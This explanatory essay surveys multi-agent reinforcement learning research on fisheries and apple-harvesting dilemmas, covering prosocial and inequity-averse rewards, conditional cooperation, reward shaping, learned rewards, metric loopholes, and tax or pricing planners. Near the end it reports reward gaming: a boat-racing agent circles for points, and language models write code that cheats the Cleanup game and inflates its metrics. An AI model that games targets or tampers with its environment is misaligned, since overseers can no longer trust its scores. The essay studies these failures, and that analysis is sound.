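The fishery in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) has only two agents, who live on opposite sides of a lake. Each side is a five-by-five grid, and an agent sees only its own side. Young fish appear at random and swim to the other side, where they mature. An agent catches a fish by walking over it. A young fish is worth 1 and a mature one 3.

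New fish appear no matter how many the agents catch, so this stock cannot collapse. Over-harvesting here means catching fish too young, which fisheries scientists call growth overfishing. It can waste much of the potential catch even when fish are plentiful.

Suppose that one fish appears on each side and that every fish is eventually caught. The payoffs are then as follows, with the first agent's listed first:

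| | Second agent leaves young fish | Second agent catches young fish |
|---|---|---|
| First agent leaves young fish | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First agent catches young fish | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the partner does, catching the young fish adds 1 to an agent's own reward and takes 3 from the partner's. With a prosocial reward that gives the partner's catch weight $w$, a young fish is worth 1 to the agent if the agent catches it and $3w$ if the fish swims across to the partner, ignoring the short delay. Leaving the fish therefore gives the agent a higher reward whenever $w$ is above 1/3.

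Above that weight, this fishery has no bad equilibrium, because a spared fish reaches the partner and is worth 3 there even if the partner is greedy. On the shared lake, by contrast, a boat has no reason to spare fish if the others will empty the water anyway. Whether a prosocial reward eliminates the bad equilibrium or only adds a good one therefore depends on what happens to the fish that one agent spares.

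Peysakhovich and Lerer trained 50 pairs of agents, rewarding each agent either for its own catch or for both agents' catches equally. The selfish pairs learned to catch every fish they could reach, while the prosocial pairs learned to let the young ones go.

Methods that estimate the value of each situation, including actor-critic methods, failed to find prosocial policies, while a plain policy-gradient method succeeded. Peysakhovich and Lerer suspect the failures arose because the reward for sparing a fish comes when the fish is out of the agent's sight. Just after a fish disappears from its side, an agent without memory cannot tell whether it ate the fish or let it swim to its partner, though the two situations lead to very different rewards.

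### When the partner is selfish

A prosocial agent that meets a selfish one in this fishery keeps sending it mature fish and gets nothing back. In the table above, the prosocial agent gets 0 and the selfish one gets 4. The prosocial agent has no reason to stop, since its reward counts its partner's gains as its own.

The same weakness appears on the lake with five boats. Suppose one boat takes 50 tons every month and the other four have a weight of 1. Fifty tons is already the most the lake can replace, so the four maximize their own reward by catching nothing. After a year, the selfish boat has landed 600 tons and the others none, which counts as a complete success under the four boats' objective.

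Training with shared rewards does not remove the temptation to act selfishly either. When Willis and colleagues mixed restrained and selfish policies in their seven-agent apple game, an agent always ate more apples with the selfish policy, however many of the others were restrained.

Peysakhovich and Lerer's remedy, which they call consequentialist conditional cooperation, is to cooperate only as long as it works. Their agent has two trained policies, one prosocial and one selfish, and chooses between them based on its own past rewards. It doesn't need to know what its partner did.

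Let $\rho_{CC}$ be an agent's average reward per step when both agents are prosocial, and $\rho_{CD}$ its average when it is prosocial and its partner selfish. The threshold lies between them:

$$T = (1-\delta)\,\rho_{CC} + \delta\,\rho_{CD}, \qquad 0 < \delta < 1$$

The agent follows the prosocial policy while its average reward so far is above $T$, and the selfish policy otherwise. A larger $\delta$ makes the agent more lenient. In the simplified table, $\rho_{CC} = 3$ and $\rho_{CD} = 0$, so with $\delta = 0.05$ the agent stops sparing young fish when its average reward falls below 2.85 per fish.

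Over a long enough game, the rule gives two guarantees:

- If the partner always follows the prosocial policy, both agents' average rewards approach $\rho_{CC}$.
- If the partner's behaviour holds the agent's average below $T$, the partner's own average ends up no higher than $\rho_{DD}$, the reward when both are selfish. This is less than it would have earned by cooperating.

The second guarantee is easier to prove. If the agent's average settles below $T$, the agent is always selfish from some point on. Two selfish policies form a Nash equilibrium, so the partner cannot get more than $\rho_{DD}$ against a selfish agent.

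For the first, bad luck may push the agent's average below the threshold $T$ even though its partner is cooperating. The agent then fishes selfishly against a cooperative partner, which by assumption earns it at least $\rho_{CC}$, so its average climbs back above $T$. Eventually it builds up a reserve large enough to absorb ordinary bad luck, and from then on both agents cooperate.

A partner can still cheat a little without triggering the rule, by catching so few young fish that the agent's average stays above $T$. With $\delta = 0.05$ in the simplified table, it could take about one young fish in twenty. The rule also doesn't protect against a partner that is willing to lose reward itself to do harm.

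In practice, the agent needs a threshold for every moment in a game of limited length. Peysakhovich and Lerer simulated 32 games between two prosocial agents and 32 between a prosocial and a selfish one, alongside the real game. They replaced $\rho_{CC}$ with a low result from the games between two prosocial agents (the tenth percentile in their fishery example), so that the agent would not treat a slow start as cheating.

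Agents drawn from the trained pool then played 1,000-step games against partners they had never met. The conditional agents soon stopped losing fish to selfish partners and kept cooperating with prosocial ones. They also did well when paired with each other, and a partner earned more by cooperating with them than by being greedy.

The proof requires that long-run rewards do not depend on where the game starts. That holds in this fishery because new fish keep coming, but it fails in a lake where the fish stock can collapse. There, an agent that waits for its catches to fall may notice the cheating only when no fish are left, and switching policies cannot bring them back.

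Noisy rewards create another delay. Peysakhovich and Lerer demonstrated this with a version of Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 and the opponent loses 2, so the best joint plan is never to score. In the risky version, the opponent loses 20 with a probability of 10 per cent and otherwise loses nothing. The average loss per goal is still 2, but the standard deviation is 6. After nine goals, the expected total loss of 18 is only as large as its standard deviation.

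The table compares the ordinary game with the risky one. "Safety" is what an agent gets against a selfish partner, minus what a selfish agent would get in its place. "Incentive" is how much more a partner gets by cooperating than by being selfish.

| Agent | Reward with its own kind | Safety | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 0 → −0.7 | −18.4 → −23.6 | −12.3 → −12.8 |
| Always selfish | −5.9 → −5.8 | 0 → 0 | −18.4 → −22.6 |
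| Conditional on past rewards | 0 → −0.2 | −4.6 → −12.2 | 3.3 → −5.7 |
| Conditional on partner's actions | −1.6 → −3.6 | −5.2 → −3.1 | 2.6 → 2.5 |

In the risky game, the agent that relied on past rewards took so long to detect selfish partners that they gained by cheating it. The agent in the last row judged each of its partner's actions by their expected consequences, so chance had little effect on its safety. But this method requires much more computation, and the agent must see its partner's actions, which the two fishing agents cannot do. Real catches vary with weather and season, so a fisher who relies on catches alone would also be slow to detect selfish partners.

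### Envy and guilt

A prosocial reward depends on how much the others catch. Other social preferences depend on how an agent's catch compares with theirs. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapted a reward of this kind from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0)$$

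The $\alpha$ term penalizes an agent for having less than others, and the $\beta$ term penalizes it for having more. Hughes and colleagues call these simplified models of envy and guilt. Their results were strongest with $\alpha = 5$ and $\beta = 0.05$.

Agents rarely eat apples in the same step, so comparing their rewards step by step would make little sense. Hughes and colleagues instead compare running totals in which older rewards count less, $e_j^t = \gamma\lambda e_j^{t-1} + r_j^t$, where $\lambda$ sets how quickly old rewards fade. Every agent can observe all the running totals.

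On the lake, these terms alone would do little to protect the fish. If five boats each catch 20 tons and empty the lake, their catches are equal, so both penalties are zero. If one boat takes 15 tons while the other four take 10 each, its guilt penalty at $\beta = 0.05$ is only 0.25 tons, compared with an immediate gain of 5. Envy could make overfishing worse. A boat that takes 10 tons while the others take 15 each has an adjusted reward of $10 - 25 = -15$ that month, and the quickest way to improve it is to ask for 15 as well.

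In the apple game that Hughes and colleagues used, the five agents can also act on envy by firing a beam at a rival. Each shot takes 1 point from the shooter and 50 from the target. With $\alpha = 5$ and four rivals, every point taken from a rival who is ahead reduces the shooter's envy penalty by 1.25, so an agent gains by firing at anybody who is a few apples ahead.

With this beam, envy improved the harvest and its sustainability much more than guilt did. One envious agent among five was enough for a sustainable outcome. The agents that pulled ahead were usually eating too fast, and they received the fine while doing so. Selfish agents could therefore learn restraint from an immediate penalty, without having to connect an apple eaten now with a bare patch much later.

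When Hughes and colleagues delayed the envy signal, its benefit disappeared. The group with policing ate far more apples than agents without social preferences, but lost much of the gain to fines. Comparing apples eaten would therefore make the outcome look much better than comparing total reward.

Guilt had only a small effect in the apple game, even when all five agents had it. Hughes and colleagues explain that guilt gives a noisy signal there, because which agent is ahead depends on the changing arrangement of apples.

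The results were reversed in the other game, Cleanup, where apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to clear waste from the water supply. Guilt worked well, with two of the five agents doing most of the cleaning. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt directly by cleaning, which makes more apples grow for the others. Envy had no benefit, because fining a rival does not clear any waste.

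Selfish agents can exploit guilty agents, as they can unconditionally prosocial ones. Hughes and colleagues infer this about guilty agents from Cleanup, where cooperation required a large proportion of the group to be guilty. Envious agents are harder to exploit because they retaliate, but the retaliation hurts everyone.

Both terms also penalize any difference in catch, but an equal split may be unfair if one boat feeds a crew twice as large as another's. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) replaces equality with fairness as the social incentive for agents that differ.

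### A target for the split

Psychologists describe how people like to divide things between themselves and others as their social value orientation. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a reward by expressing each division as an angle:

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}, \qquad U_i = r_i - k\,\big|\theta_i^{\text{target}} - \theta\big|$$

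Here $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents and $k$ sets the strength of the preference. An angle of 0° means the agent gets everything, 45° means it gets as much as the others on average, and 90° means the others get everything. Each agent has its own target angle and loses reward when the actual division differs from it.

The angle doesn't depend on how much there is to divide, so five apples each and fifty apples each both give 45°. Agents can meet a 45° target by sharing a ruined resource equally, just as they can satisfy a dislike of inequality that way.

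McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents in a game with separate patches of apples, where five agents played together at a time. In some populations all agents had the same target, while in others the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation between 5.6° and 11.3°.

| Mean target | Population | Collective return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Same target | 588 | 0.90 |
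| 45° | Same target | 666 | 0.97 |
| 90° | Same target | 1,553 | 0.29 |
| 15° | Mixed | 553 | 0.90 |
| 30° | Mixed | 659 | 0.94 |
| 45° | Mixed | 764 | 0.95 |
| 60° | Mixed | 861 | 0.91 |
| 75° | Mixed | 1,168 | 0.76 |

Populations of pure altruists collected by far the most apples, but most of the harvest went to a few agents. Because each agent was rewarded only for the apples others ate, most learned to hold back while a minority specialised in eating. The five team-reward boats on the lake also divided their catch unequally, but their reward did not depend on the split. The altruists' unequal split is close to what most of them were trained to want.

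McKee and colleagues also compared median returns, to account for both the size of the harvest and its distribution. The median was 27.8 in the mixed populations and 15.8 in those with a single target, and they conclude that diversity helps.

The comparison isolates diversity poorly. The single-target group includes the altruists, whose harvest went to so few agents that their median was probably very low, and it has no population at 60° or 75°, where the mixed populations did best. The two groups can be compared directly only at 45°, where the mixed populations collected 764 and the single-target ones 666, with almost the same equality. That difference is well within the mixed populations' standard deviation of 236. The mean target seems to have mattered more than the mixture, although among populations with a high mean, a wider spread of targets went with a slightly higher median.

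In one mixed population with a mean target of 75°, McKee and colleagues also found that agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch. These agents also kept farther away from others, which spread the harvesting over more patches and made it less likely that several agents would deplete the same patch together.

A mixed population may be more useful for training other agents than for conserving apples. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) found that agents with varied targets learn clearly different policies in several kinds of dilemma. In some situations, an agent that had learned to respond to this variety did better with new partners.

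## Can the reward be built from the social outcome itself?

A prosocial reward protects the fish only indirectly, through the value an agent puts on its neighbours' catches. A designer could instead base the reward on the outcome itself, for example by giving every agent a reward for the fish left in the water. The results depend on the size of this reward and exactly what it measures.

### A bonus for fish left in the water

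Consider the simplified lake with 20 boats, 400 tons of fish and γ = 0.9, where a selfish boat does better to strip the lake. Each month every boat now receives its own catch plus a bonus of $b$ for each ton that remains after fishing. If the other 19 boats take 10 tons each, the last boat's options are worth the following:

| Bonus per ton left ($b$) | Take 10 tons a month | Strip the lake | Take nothing |
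|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 210 | 0 |
| 0.03 | 160 | 210 | 63 |
| 0.1 | 300 | 210 | 210 |
| 0.5 | 1,100 | 210 | 1,050 |
| 1.2 | 2,500 | 210 | 2,520 |

With a bonus of $b = 0.03$, stripping the lake still earns a higher reward than restraint. Restraint becomes the best choice once $b$ exceeds 0.055. If $b$ exceeds 1, leaving a ton of fish in the lake earns more than catching it, so every boat stops fishing and no one benefits from the full lake.

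The range from 0.055 to 1 applies only to boats that each consider their own choice alone. At $b = 0.1$, a boat in a restrained fleet receives $10 + 0.1 \times 200 = 30$ a month. If nobody fished, it would receive $0.1 \times 400 = 40$. Boats that maximise a team reward, or that choose what they would like every boat to do, would therefore stop fishing as soon as $b$ exceeded 0.05, which is below the 0.055 needed to restrain selfish boats.

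The bonus also fails if the other boats are already grabbing. On the five-boat lake, they leave no fish, so the remaining boat can't earn the bonus, whatever the value of $b$.

A penalty for over-use avoids this problem because it depends on a boat's own catch. Suppose each boat loses $p$ in reward for every ton it catches above its fair share, which is 10 tons when the lake is full. If the other four boats ask for 50 tons each, the fifth can also ask for 50 and catch about 20, for a reward of $20 - 10p$, or ask for 10 and catch 10, for a reward of 10. Asking for 10 earns the higher reward if $p$ is above 1, even though the other boats do not hold back.

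But the designer has to know the fair share. If the penalty starts at 5 tons per boat, the boats catch half of what they safely could. If it starts at 15, they can take 75 tons from a full lake without penalty, and the stock halves.

A hand-written bonus can also fail because the agents don't learn to earn it. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) trained simple Q-learners in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if somebody clears waste, and gave them a bonus for cleaning and a share of the group's reward. They finished with an efficiency of −0.16, while a fixed program that walked to the nearest apple and never cleaned scored 0.10.

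### Shaping that leaves the incentives alone

Designers often add bonuses to speed up learning, and some of these have backfired. *Multi-Agent Credit Assignment in Stochastic Resource Management Games* (Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1998 case in which an agent learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal received a bonus for staying balanced. The agent learned to ride in circles because it could collect more reward that way than by reaching the goal.

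Potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, rules out such loops. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a number that expresses how desirable the state is. The agent then receives an extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$:

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

An agent that goes round in a circle pays back on the way out what it gained on the way in. Over a whole game, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the starting potential:

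$$F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \gamma^2 F_2 + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

Suppose the potential on the 20-boat lake is 0.1 per ton of stock, or 40 for a full lake. Under restraint the lake is full every month, so the shaping reward is $0.9 \times 40 - 40 = -4$ each month, worth −40 in total. If the boat strips the lake, the potential drops from 40 to 0 and the boat receives −40 at once. Restraint is now worth $100 - 40 = 60$ and stripping $210 - 40 = 170$, so the boat still gains 110 by stripping, the same as without the shaping reward.

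Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved that adding a potential-based reward leaves every Nash equilibrium in place and creates no new ones, for any number of agents with different interests. They also proved that any other kind of shaping reward may change the equilibria in some game.

Potential-based shaping leaves the equilibria unchanged, which is useful when the original reward already matches what the designer wants. *MARS-RA* (2026) relies on this property to add estimates of each agent's contribution in a cooperative task without changing the goal. But in a fishery where selfish agents have no reason to conserve, the designer needs to change the equilibria.

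Potential-based shaping can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach. With five boats, restraint and grabbing are both stable, so a good potential might guide boats towards restraint early in training, while a bad one can guide them towards grabbing. *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019) notes that fixed shaping functions may lead agents to a less desirable equilibrium.

Mannion and colleagues tested shaping on a shared pasture. Each of 20 agents repeatedly chose how many animals to graze, from none to six. The pasture could feed 80 animals well, and beyond that number every animal gained value more slowly. The best plan, four animals each, earned the group \$80,000 per episode, while six each earned \$48,000. One of their shaping potentials favoured grazing exactly four animals, and they applied it either to an agent's state or directly to its chosen action.

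| Agents' reward | No shaping | Potential on the state | Potential on the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own animals' gain | \$49,282 | \$49,238 | \$79,272 |
| Whole group's gain | \$78,657 | \$78,562 | \$79,247 |

Selfish agents overgrazed as much as before when the potential depended on the state, but came within 1 per cent of the best result when it depended on the action. Their incentives had not changed, though. If the other 19 agents graze four animals each, an agent earns \$5,820 with six animals and only \$4,000 with four. The potential influenced what the agents learned in 20,000 episodes, and longer training might have undone that. It also encoded the right answer, which a designer seldom knows.

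Another state-based potential, which favoured grazing more animals while the pasture had room, raised the selfish agents' total to \$76,922. The theorem is about which policies are stable, not which ones learners reach in a limited time, so this result doesn't contradict it.

### Learning the reward from ranked episodes

It is easier to judge that one fishing season went better than another than to say what each ton left in the water was worth. In August 2026, Caftory and colleagues used this idea in the apple game, where apples regrow only near other apples. Their method, Multi-Agent Reward Prediction (MARP), has four steps:

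1. Five agents play an episode, each choosing actions from its own small view of the map.
2. A program acts as the judge. It scores the whole episode with a social metric, such as efficiency, and stores the result.
3. The judge ranks pairs of stored episodes by score. A neural network shared by all the agents learns to assign a reward to each observation and action, so that the better episode in each pair has the higher total.
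4. Each agent trains independently with PPO on the rewards that the network predicts for its own actions.

The network learns from the rankings through the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn scores into probabilities. If $S_x$ and $S_y$ are the total predicted rewards in episodes $x$ and $y$, the predicted probability that $x$ is the better one is

$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{S_x}}{e^{S_x} + e^{S_y}}$$

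Equal totals give a probability of 50 per cent, and a lead of 3 gives 95 per cent. Training adjusts the rewards to make the judge's rankings more probable and gives more weight to pairs whose scores differ widely.

For example, suppose the network distinguishes only between apples with others nearby and lone apples, and starts by valuing both at 0. In episode A the agents eat 20 apples that have neighbours and 10 lone ones. In episode B they eat 48 and 2. The judge prefers B, which has the larger total, but the network gives each episode an even chance. One update with a step size of 0.01 changes the two values as follows:

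$$\text{with neighbours: } 0.01 \times 0.5 \times (48 - 20) = 0.14, \qquad \text{lone: } 0.01 \times 0.5 \times (2 - 10) = -0.04$$

The predicted totals are now 2.4 for A and 6.64 for B, so the network gives B a 99 per cent chance of being better. It has also learned to discourage eating lone apples, although nobody programmed in how apples grow.

The network could have ranked every episode correctly without learning to give lone apples a lower reward. Efficiency depends only on the number of apples eaten, so a reward of 1 for every apple would also rank all episodes correctly. The network gives lone apples a lower reward because agents eat more of them in bad episodes. This is a correlation, and relying on it could produce misleading rewards in another game. Caftory and colleagues do not claim that their network finds the one correct way to divide credit among actions.

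The paper compares two versions. In the Joint-Episode version, the network compares the actions of all agents in one episode with those of all agents in another, as in the example. In the Local-Trajectory version, it compares one agent's actions from each episode, and each agent gets its group's ranking. An agent that held back while the others took everything on the map therefore counts as a bad example.

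PPO agents rewarded for their own apples never recovered from the collapse, even with longer training and different settings. Agents trained for efficiency with either version of MARP escaped the collapse and kept harvesting.

In the Joint-Episode version, the network learned to value an apple less when no others grew around it. The Local-Trajectory network showed no such significant difference, yet its agents also escaped the collapse, so valuing lone apples less can't be the whole explanation. Caftory and colleagues suggest that the store of past episodes also helps, because it preserves examples from before the collapse. Ordinary PPO learns only from recent play, so once every agent is greedy, it has no better behaviour to learn from.

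When the Local-Trajectory version was trained for efficiency alone, equality fell steadily, much as it did among the team-reward boats on the lake. When the judge instead ranked episodes by efficiency multiplied by equality, both versions ended with high equality, after a deeper slump early in training. On the lake, five boats that take 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 tons a month have an efficiency of 50 and an equality of 0.72, so they score 36. An equal split of the same catch scores 50. An equal catch of 1 ton each scores only 5, so the boats cannot get a high score through equality alone.

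Caftory and colleagues also paired efficiency with sustainability and with peace. In each case the second metric improved and efficiency did not fall.

The result is promising, but the test covered only one game and five training runs per method, with agents that all learn in similar ways. The judge calculated each metric exactly and was always consistent, which human judges would not be. Episode scores also give little information about rare actions with large effects.

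Caftory and colleagues did not compare their method with a plain team reward, so their experiment does not establish that learning the reward works better than sharing it. The PPO agents that failed were rewarded only for their own apples, while a judge that ranks by efficiency rewards the group's total. A team reward does the same without a learned network, and it was enough to keep PPO agents from stripping the apple maps in the experiments by Guo and colleagues. The advantage of a learned reward is clearer for goals such as equality, which are hard to divide into a reward for each step.

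Another way to aim for fairness is to train directly on a total that gives more weight to agents with less. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) does this with a standard formula from economics:

$$W = \sum_i \frac{R_i^{\,1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 0$ this is the plain total, and at higher values an extra apple counts for more if it goes to an agent that has few. In both an apple-harvesting game and Cleanup, a higher $\alpha$ generally made the outcome more equal. At $\alpha = 1.5$, however, one of the two algorithms had sharp drops in total apples during training in Cleanup.

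### How to score well without fishing well

Perolat and colleagues designed their social metrics to describe what agents had done. Most of these metrics have loopholes when used as targets. The table compares three ways five boats could spend a year on a lake that starts full of fish.

| Each boat's catch | Total catch (tons) | Equality | Average month of catches | Months survived | Over-usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
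| 10 tons every month | 600 | 1 | 6.5 | 12 | 0% |
| Nothing until month 12, then 20 tons | 100 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 8% |
| Nothing until month 12, then 5 tons | 25 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0% |

The sustainability metric averages the times of the catches. Boats that wait all year and then empty the lake therefore get the highest possible score, almost twice that of boats that fish sustainably, even though they catch a sixth as much and leave no fish. In the last row, the boats get the best possible score on every metric except the catch, which is about 4 per cent of the maximum possible.

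*Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) calculates this metric with collection times measured as a fraction of the episode, so agents that collect apples at a constant rate score 0.5. A much lower score suggests that the apples ran out early, while a much higher one means that the agents collected most of their apples late, which doesn't make the harvest more sustainable.

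Over-usage has a different flaw. It measures the share of boats that take too much, regardless of how much they take. If one boat takes 50 tons from a full lake and the other four take 10 each, over-usage that month is 20 per cent and only 10 tons remain. If all five take 15 tons, over-usage is 100 per cent but 25 tons remain. A fleet trained to reduce over-usage would prefer the first pattern, even though it leaves fewer fish.

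The equality formula is unreliable when rewards can be negative, for example when agents lose reward for cleaning or are fined. Two agents with total rewards of −10 and −2 get a score of $1 - 16/(4 \times -12) = 1.33$, which is higher than the score of 1 for perfect equality. Guo and colleagues measure conservation by the number of apples left on the map, which agents could maximise by never eating any.

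Multiplying metrics closes only some of these loopholes. Efficiency times sustainability gives the restrained fleet a score of $50 \times 6.5 = 325$ and the fleet that waits and then strips the lake a score of $8.3 \times 12 = 100$. But a fleet that fishes sustainably for eleven months and empties the lake in the twelfth lands 650 tons and scores 352, more than the restrained fleet. To prevent this, the designer has to include the value of the fish left at the end of the episode in the reward.

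### What has gone wrong in practice

These loopholes follow from the formulas, and none of the trained agents described here exploited one by waiting and then stripping the stock. In the runs by Bharadwaj and colleagues, however, boats that had almost stopped fishing scored perfectly on survival and over-usage, and boats that emptied the lake in a month still scored 0.90 on equality. Neither group trained on those metrics, so they weren't exploiting them, but the scores alone would have misled a designer.

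Gallego's experiments include a similar case in Gathering, where apples reappear on a fixed timer and cannot run out. The simple Q-learners had the highest sustainability score, 508, but an efficiency of only 0.77. The best policy scored 503 on sustainability and 4.59 on efficiency.

A more dramatic failure occurred in Cleanup. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (Gallego, 2026) had language models write a single program to control all ten agents, and used automated methods to improve the models' instructions or the surrounding code. One method, which rewrote only the instructions, was meant to raise the return of the worst-off agent. In one run it produced a program in which every agent cleaned and none ate. Equality was 1.00, the maximum, but efficiency was −2.87. The averages imply that the worst-off agent's return was about −300, so the search had failed to meet its objective rather than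 found a way to exploit it.

The same study provides good evidence that the choice of target affects who bears the burden. A coding agent that could also change the surrounding code ran separate searches for high efficiency and for a high return to the worst-off agent. The table shows the average results when Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the programs.

| Target | Efficiency | Equality | Return of worst-off agent |
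|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 3.20 | 0.55 | −211 |
| Worst-off agent's return | 3.16 | 0.98 | 290 |

When the target was efficiency, some agents always cleaned while others ate. When the target was the worst-off agent's return, the agents took turns, and the total return barely fell, though with Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the program, efficiency dropped from 3.12 to 2.57. Because one program controlled every agent, no agent could refuse its turn. The results therefore show how agents behave under each target when cooperation is guaranteed, but not whether selfish agents would accept the same arrangement.

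Clear cases of agents exploiting a measured target come from outside fisheries. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course. It found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and never finished the race, yet its score was on average about 20 per cent higher than that of human players.

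Agents can also tamper with the game that produces the metrics. Gallego asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find ways to cheat in Cleanup, and it wrote five attacks, including programs that moved an agent straight onto apples or removed waste without cleaning. The attacks raised the cheating agent's reward by up to 59 times and also improved the measured social metrics. He found no such cheating when he just asked the models to write good policies.

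Social metrics can be useful without being targets. In the same experiments, Gallego told the models to maximise the average reward, and in some runs he also showed them the four social metrics after each attempt. In Cleanup, showing the metrics raised Gemini's efficiency from 1.79 to 2.75 and its equality from 0.13 to 0.54. Gallego's explanation is that a low total reward can mean either too few cleaners or too many. Low sustainability points to too few, because the apples stop growing, and low equality points to too many, because the cleaners miss out on apples while others eat.

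## Can prices, taxes or allocation rules do the work instead?

Most of the remedies so far require somebody to choose what the agents want, which a programmer can do in a simulation but nobody can do with the owner of a real fishing boat. Dougherty, Greenberg and Kwiatkowski raised this objection in a write-up of their project at AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams try out safety research. They considered it unrealistic to reward agents for a weighted mix of their own wealth and the state of the resource, as Zhu and Kirley had done earlier, because convincing users to harvest more sustainably will probably not solve most real commons problems.

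Dougherty and colleagues tried changing what the agents knew instead. In a copy of Perolat and colleagues' apple game, ten selfish agents could see a reputation score for every agent in view. An agent's score fell when it ate an apple or fired its beam, and rose when it passed an apple by. Isolated apples affected the score most. The researchers hoped that agents would learn to fire at greedy neighbours and spare careful ones. The agents fired slightly less often, but their rewards, sustainability and equality hardly changed, and it was not clear that they hit greedy agents more. One likely reason is that an agent that drives off a greedy neighbour shares the benefit with all the others.

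Taxes, prices, quotas and contracts do more than inform users. They change which actions benefit users without making them less selfish. In a simulation, this differs little from changing what agents want, since a tax and a penalty in the reward can be the same number. In a real fishery, a government can tax a boat's catch without changing what the owner wants, as long as it can measure the catch and collect the tax.

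### The tax that makes restraint pay

In the simplified lake with 20 boats and γ = 0.9, restraint is worth 100 tons to a boat and stripping the lake is worth 210. A tax of half of every catch would not help, because it would cut these values to 50 and 105, and stripping would still be worth more than twice as much. *AI-driven Prices for Externalities and Sustainability in Production Markets* (Danassis, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) derives a similar result for a sole owner whose costs don't depend on effort. The formula for an intermediate catch contains the ratio of this month's price to next month's, so a constant tax cancels out. If fishing costs money, a flat tax can make some of it unprofitable, but the simplified lake has no such costs.

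The tax must apply to the tons that shrink the stock. Suppose each boat pays $\tau$ for every ton it catches above its equal share of half the stock. Assume also that the other boats keep to their shares.

1. If the boat catches one ton too many, it keeps $1-\tau$.
2. If it leaves the ton, the ton becomes two. The fleet catches one of these next month, and the boat's share of that catch is $1/N$.
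3. The other ton stays in the water and doubles again, so the boat gets $1/N$ of a ton every month from then on. That is worth $\gamma/\big(N(1-\gamma)\big)$ now, or $9/N$ at γ = 0.9.
4. Leaving the ton therefore pays if

$$\tau \ge 1 - \frac{\gamma}{N(1-\gamma)}$$

| Boats | Smallest tax per excess ton (γ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 9 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 0.82 |
| 200 | 0.955 |
| 1,000 | 0.991 |

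Economists usually set a tax equal to the harm that an action does to others, called a Pigouvian tax after Arthur Pigou. On the 20-boat lake, when one boat catches an excess ton, the others together lose 0.95 tons a month forever, worth 8.55 tons now. If the whole fleet cut back at once to let the lake recover, they would lose only about 1.71. The size of the tax therefore depends on a forecast of how everybody will respond. Either figure is more than enough to deter overfishing, because the tax only has to cancel what the boat gains.

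The smaller tax of 0.55 per ton works only if the other boats already limit their catch. If they are emptying the lake, the tax has to exceed 1 per ton, as does the penalty for over-use.

A tax removes the need to redesign the boats' goals, but someone must still design the goal of the planner who sets it. At a tax of 0.56, no boat in a restrained fleet strips the lake, and the tax raises nothing. At 0.54, a boat that strips the lake keeps slightly more than it would earn through restraint and pays 108 tons' worth of tax. A planner rewarded for revenue would therefore choose the lower rate, and the lake would be stripped.

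### Prices set by a learning planner

Danassis and colleagues gave this job to a reinforcement-learning agent, the planner. They extended the fishery in which boats cannot see the stock to eight boats and four kinds of fish, and added a market where the boats sell their catch. Each boat sees only the last prices, its own efforts and its revenue, which is also its reward. The planner sees the stocks, every boat's efforts, and the buyers' budgets and tastes, and sets a price for each kind of fish. The boats and the planner learn at the same time with PPO. The buyers don't learn. A new set of buyers arrives at every step with random budgets and tastes, and a program allocates the fish to give them as much total value as their budgets allow.

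The planner's reward has four parts, each with a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w_h\,\bar u_{\text{fishers}} + w_b\,\bar u_{\text{buyers}} + w_s \min_r \min(s_r - S_r,\,0) + w_f\,\text{Fair}$$

The first two parts are the fishers' average revenue and the average value that buyers get from their fish. The third is the worst shortfall of any stock $s_r$ from its unfished level $S_r$. The last is the Jain fairness index.

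The table shows the change from market-equilibrium prices, at which buyers spend their whole budgets and every fish is sold. A smaller shortfall means more fish in the water.

| What the planner maximises | Fishers' revenue | Buyers' welfare | Stock shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four parts equally | −7% | −7% | −15% |
| Fishers' revenue only | −2% | −25% | −3% |
| Buyers' welfare only | −73% | +15% | −11% |
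| Stock only | −31% | +1% | −22% |
| Fairness only | −34% | +3% | −13% |

Every planner left more fish in the water than the market did, but each left someone worse off. With equal weights, both sides lost about 7 per cent, and about 14 per cent of the catch went unsold. The planner rewarded only for the stock cut the fishers' revenue by almost a third. It could have cut revenue further, since its reward reaches its maximum only if nobody fishes. Fairness was close to perfect under market prices and changed by about 1 per cent or less under every planner, so this market is a weak test of whether a planner can make a split fairer.

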